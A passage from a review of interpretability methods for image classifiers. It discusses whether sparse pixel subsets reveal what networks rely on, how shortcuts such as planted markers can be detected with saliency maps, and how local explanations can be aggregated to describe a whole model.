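
Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks exploit real but meaningless patterns in the data. Their main evidence comes from retraining. They trained new networks on nothing but the selected pixels and tested them on pixels selected from new images. The table shows the accuracy of each combination:

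| Network that chose the pixels | Read by a new ResNet20 | Read by a new ResNet18 | Read by a new VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| (Complete images) | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy depends mostly on which network is used to select the pixels, and hardly at all on which one classifies them. ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate on complete images but 94.9% accurate on only 5% of the pixels when ResNet18 is used to select them. This looks like leakage, because the search selects pixels that preserve ResNet18's prediction, even in the test images. The selection itself can therefore reveal that prediction to the new network. Retraining with all the selected pixels set to the same colour would show how much their positions alone reveal. Random pixels are a fairer test of what the images contain, and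 networks trained on a random 5% reached 50% to 54% accuracy. Scattered pixels do contain information about the class, but far less than the selected ones seem to.

Alternatively, the small sets may work because the masked images are so unusual. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and a search guided by one network may find a combination that happens to work for that network. Consistent with this, a second ResNet18 trained on the same data recognised only 25.8% of the first one's selections. Carter and colleagues argue instead that different networks rely on different patterns. They also found that a ResNet18 trained on selected pixels classified only 21% of complete images correctly, which they attribute to complete images being so unlike the images it was trained on. By the same reasoning, the masked images are unlike those the original networks were trained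 on.

Training with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out made the smallest sufficient sets larger and raised VGG16's accuracy on corrupted images from 74.1% to 80.4%. Carter and colleagues suggest that the blanking disrupts meaningless patterns, but it also makes masked images less unusual to the classifier, so the result fits either explanation.

The experiments show that a network can be confident when given only pixels in which a person would recognise nothing. They don't show that it relies on those pixels when given the whole photograph. To test that, an experimenter could change only the selected pixels, giving them the colours of their neighbours. If the prediction stays the same, the network didn't need them. Copying the selected pixels into a photograph of another class would test whether they can change the prediction in an otherwise normal photograph.

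The locations also depend on the search. On ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom of the image because of how the search broke ties. A faster, gradient-based version, which Carter and colleagues also used for ImageNet, tended to select pixels at the edges of CIFAR-10 images. Every set is sufficient whichever search finds it, as they reply, but because the locations vary with the search, they are poor evidence of which parts of an image a network usually uses. Cropping the borders of ordinary photographs would be a better test of whether Inception v3 relies on those borders.

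### Finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the wider world. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists place beside spots they already suspect are cancerous. Measuring accuracy often doesn't expose shortcuts because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, test images usually contain the same misleading cue as the training images.

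Maps can confirm a shortcut that somebody already suspects. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on pictures of cats and cars, with a white 5 × 5 marker in the corner of every car picture. The classifier was right on 98% of the test images with the marker and 63% of those without. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on the marker when it was present, and fell on the empty corner 92% of the time when it was absent, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. This makes sense if the classifier treats an empty corner as evidence for "cat", but someone who didn't know about the marker would see only a highlighted patch of background. A bottleneck map could miss the corner if the fill looked like the background.

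In a similar test with a planted patch, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified image that did not contain the patch. The map did not show the shortcut. Tracing the prediction back to influential training images, and to the regions that mattered in them, revealed it.

Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues and tested three types of explanation, including feature attribution. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue, especially for cues such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model didn't use. *Feature salience* (2026) offers a possible reason. It argues from experiments with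 watermarks and lightness that explanations follow how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It measures whether explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut, but an auditor usually has only one model. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a method that looks for concepts recurring in the explanations of many recordings. The researchers planted five misleading sounds, and the classifiers learned four as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms.

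False alarms matter because people act on maps. In user studies described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants were learning to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw maps unrelated to the classifier did worse than those who saw no maps.

None of the bottleneck studies described here confirmed an unsuspected shortcut. The red blood cells in the leukaemia maps and the borders of the ImageNet photographs are candidates, but they still need tests that change only the suspected cue.

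### From one image to the whole model

Even a faithful map describes only one prediction. A classifier may rely on the sky to recognize one traffic light and on the lamps to recognize the next, and a shortcut may appear in only a few images. One remedy is to group similar maps and have a person inspect each group. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead divides each image into meaningful segments and tabulates how much relevance falls on each kind of segment. In its tests, the tables revealed shortcuts present in only a small share of the images.

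A pattern found across many maps still needs to be tested by experiment. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps of where a trained model uses the shortcut and where it uses the intended evidence, then intervenes on those regions inside the model to see whether its performance changes. For the planted marker, changing the input would be enough. Adding the marker to a few hundred cat pictures and counting how many the classifier then relabels "car" would measure how strongly the shortcut affects it in general.

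Retraining the classifier on unmarked pictures is a separate test, which shows whether the marker harmed training. It did if the retrained classifier does better on clean images than the original. As with ROAR, though, the result describes the new classifier and doesn't show what the original one uses.
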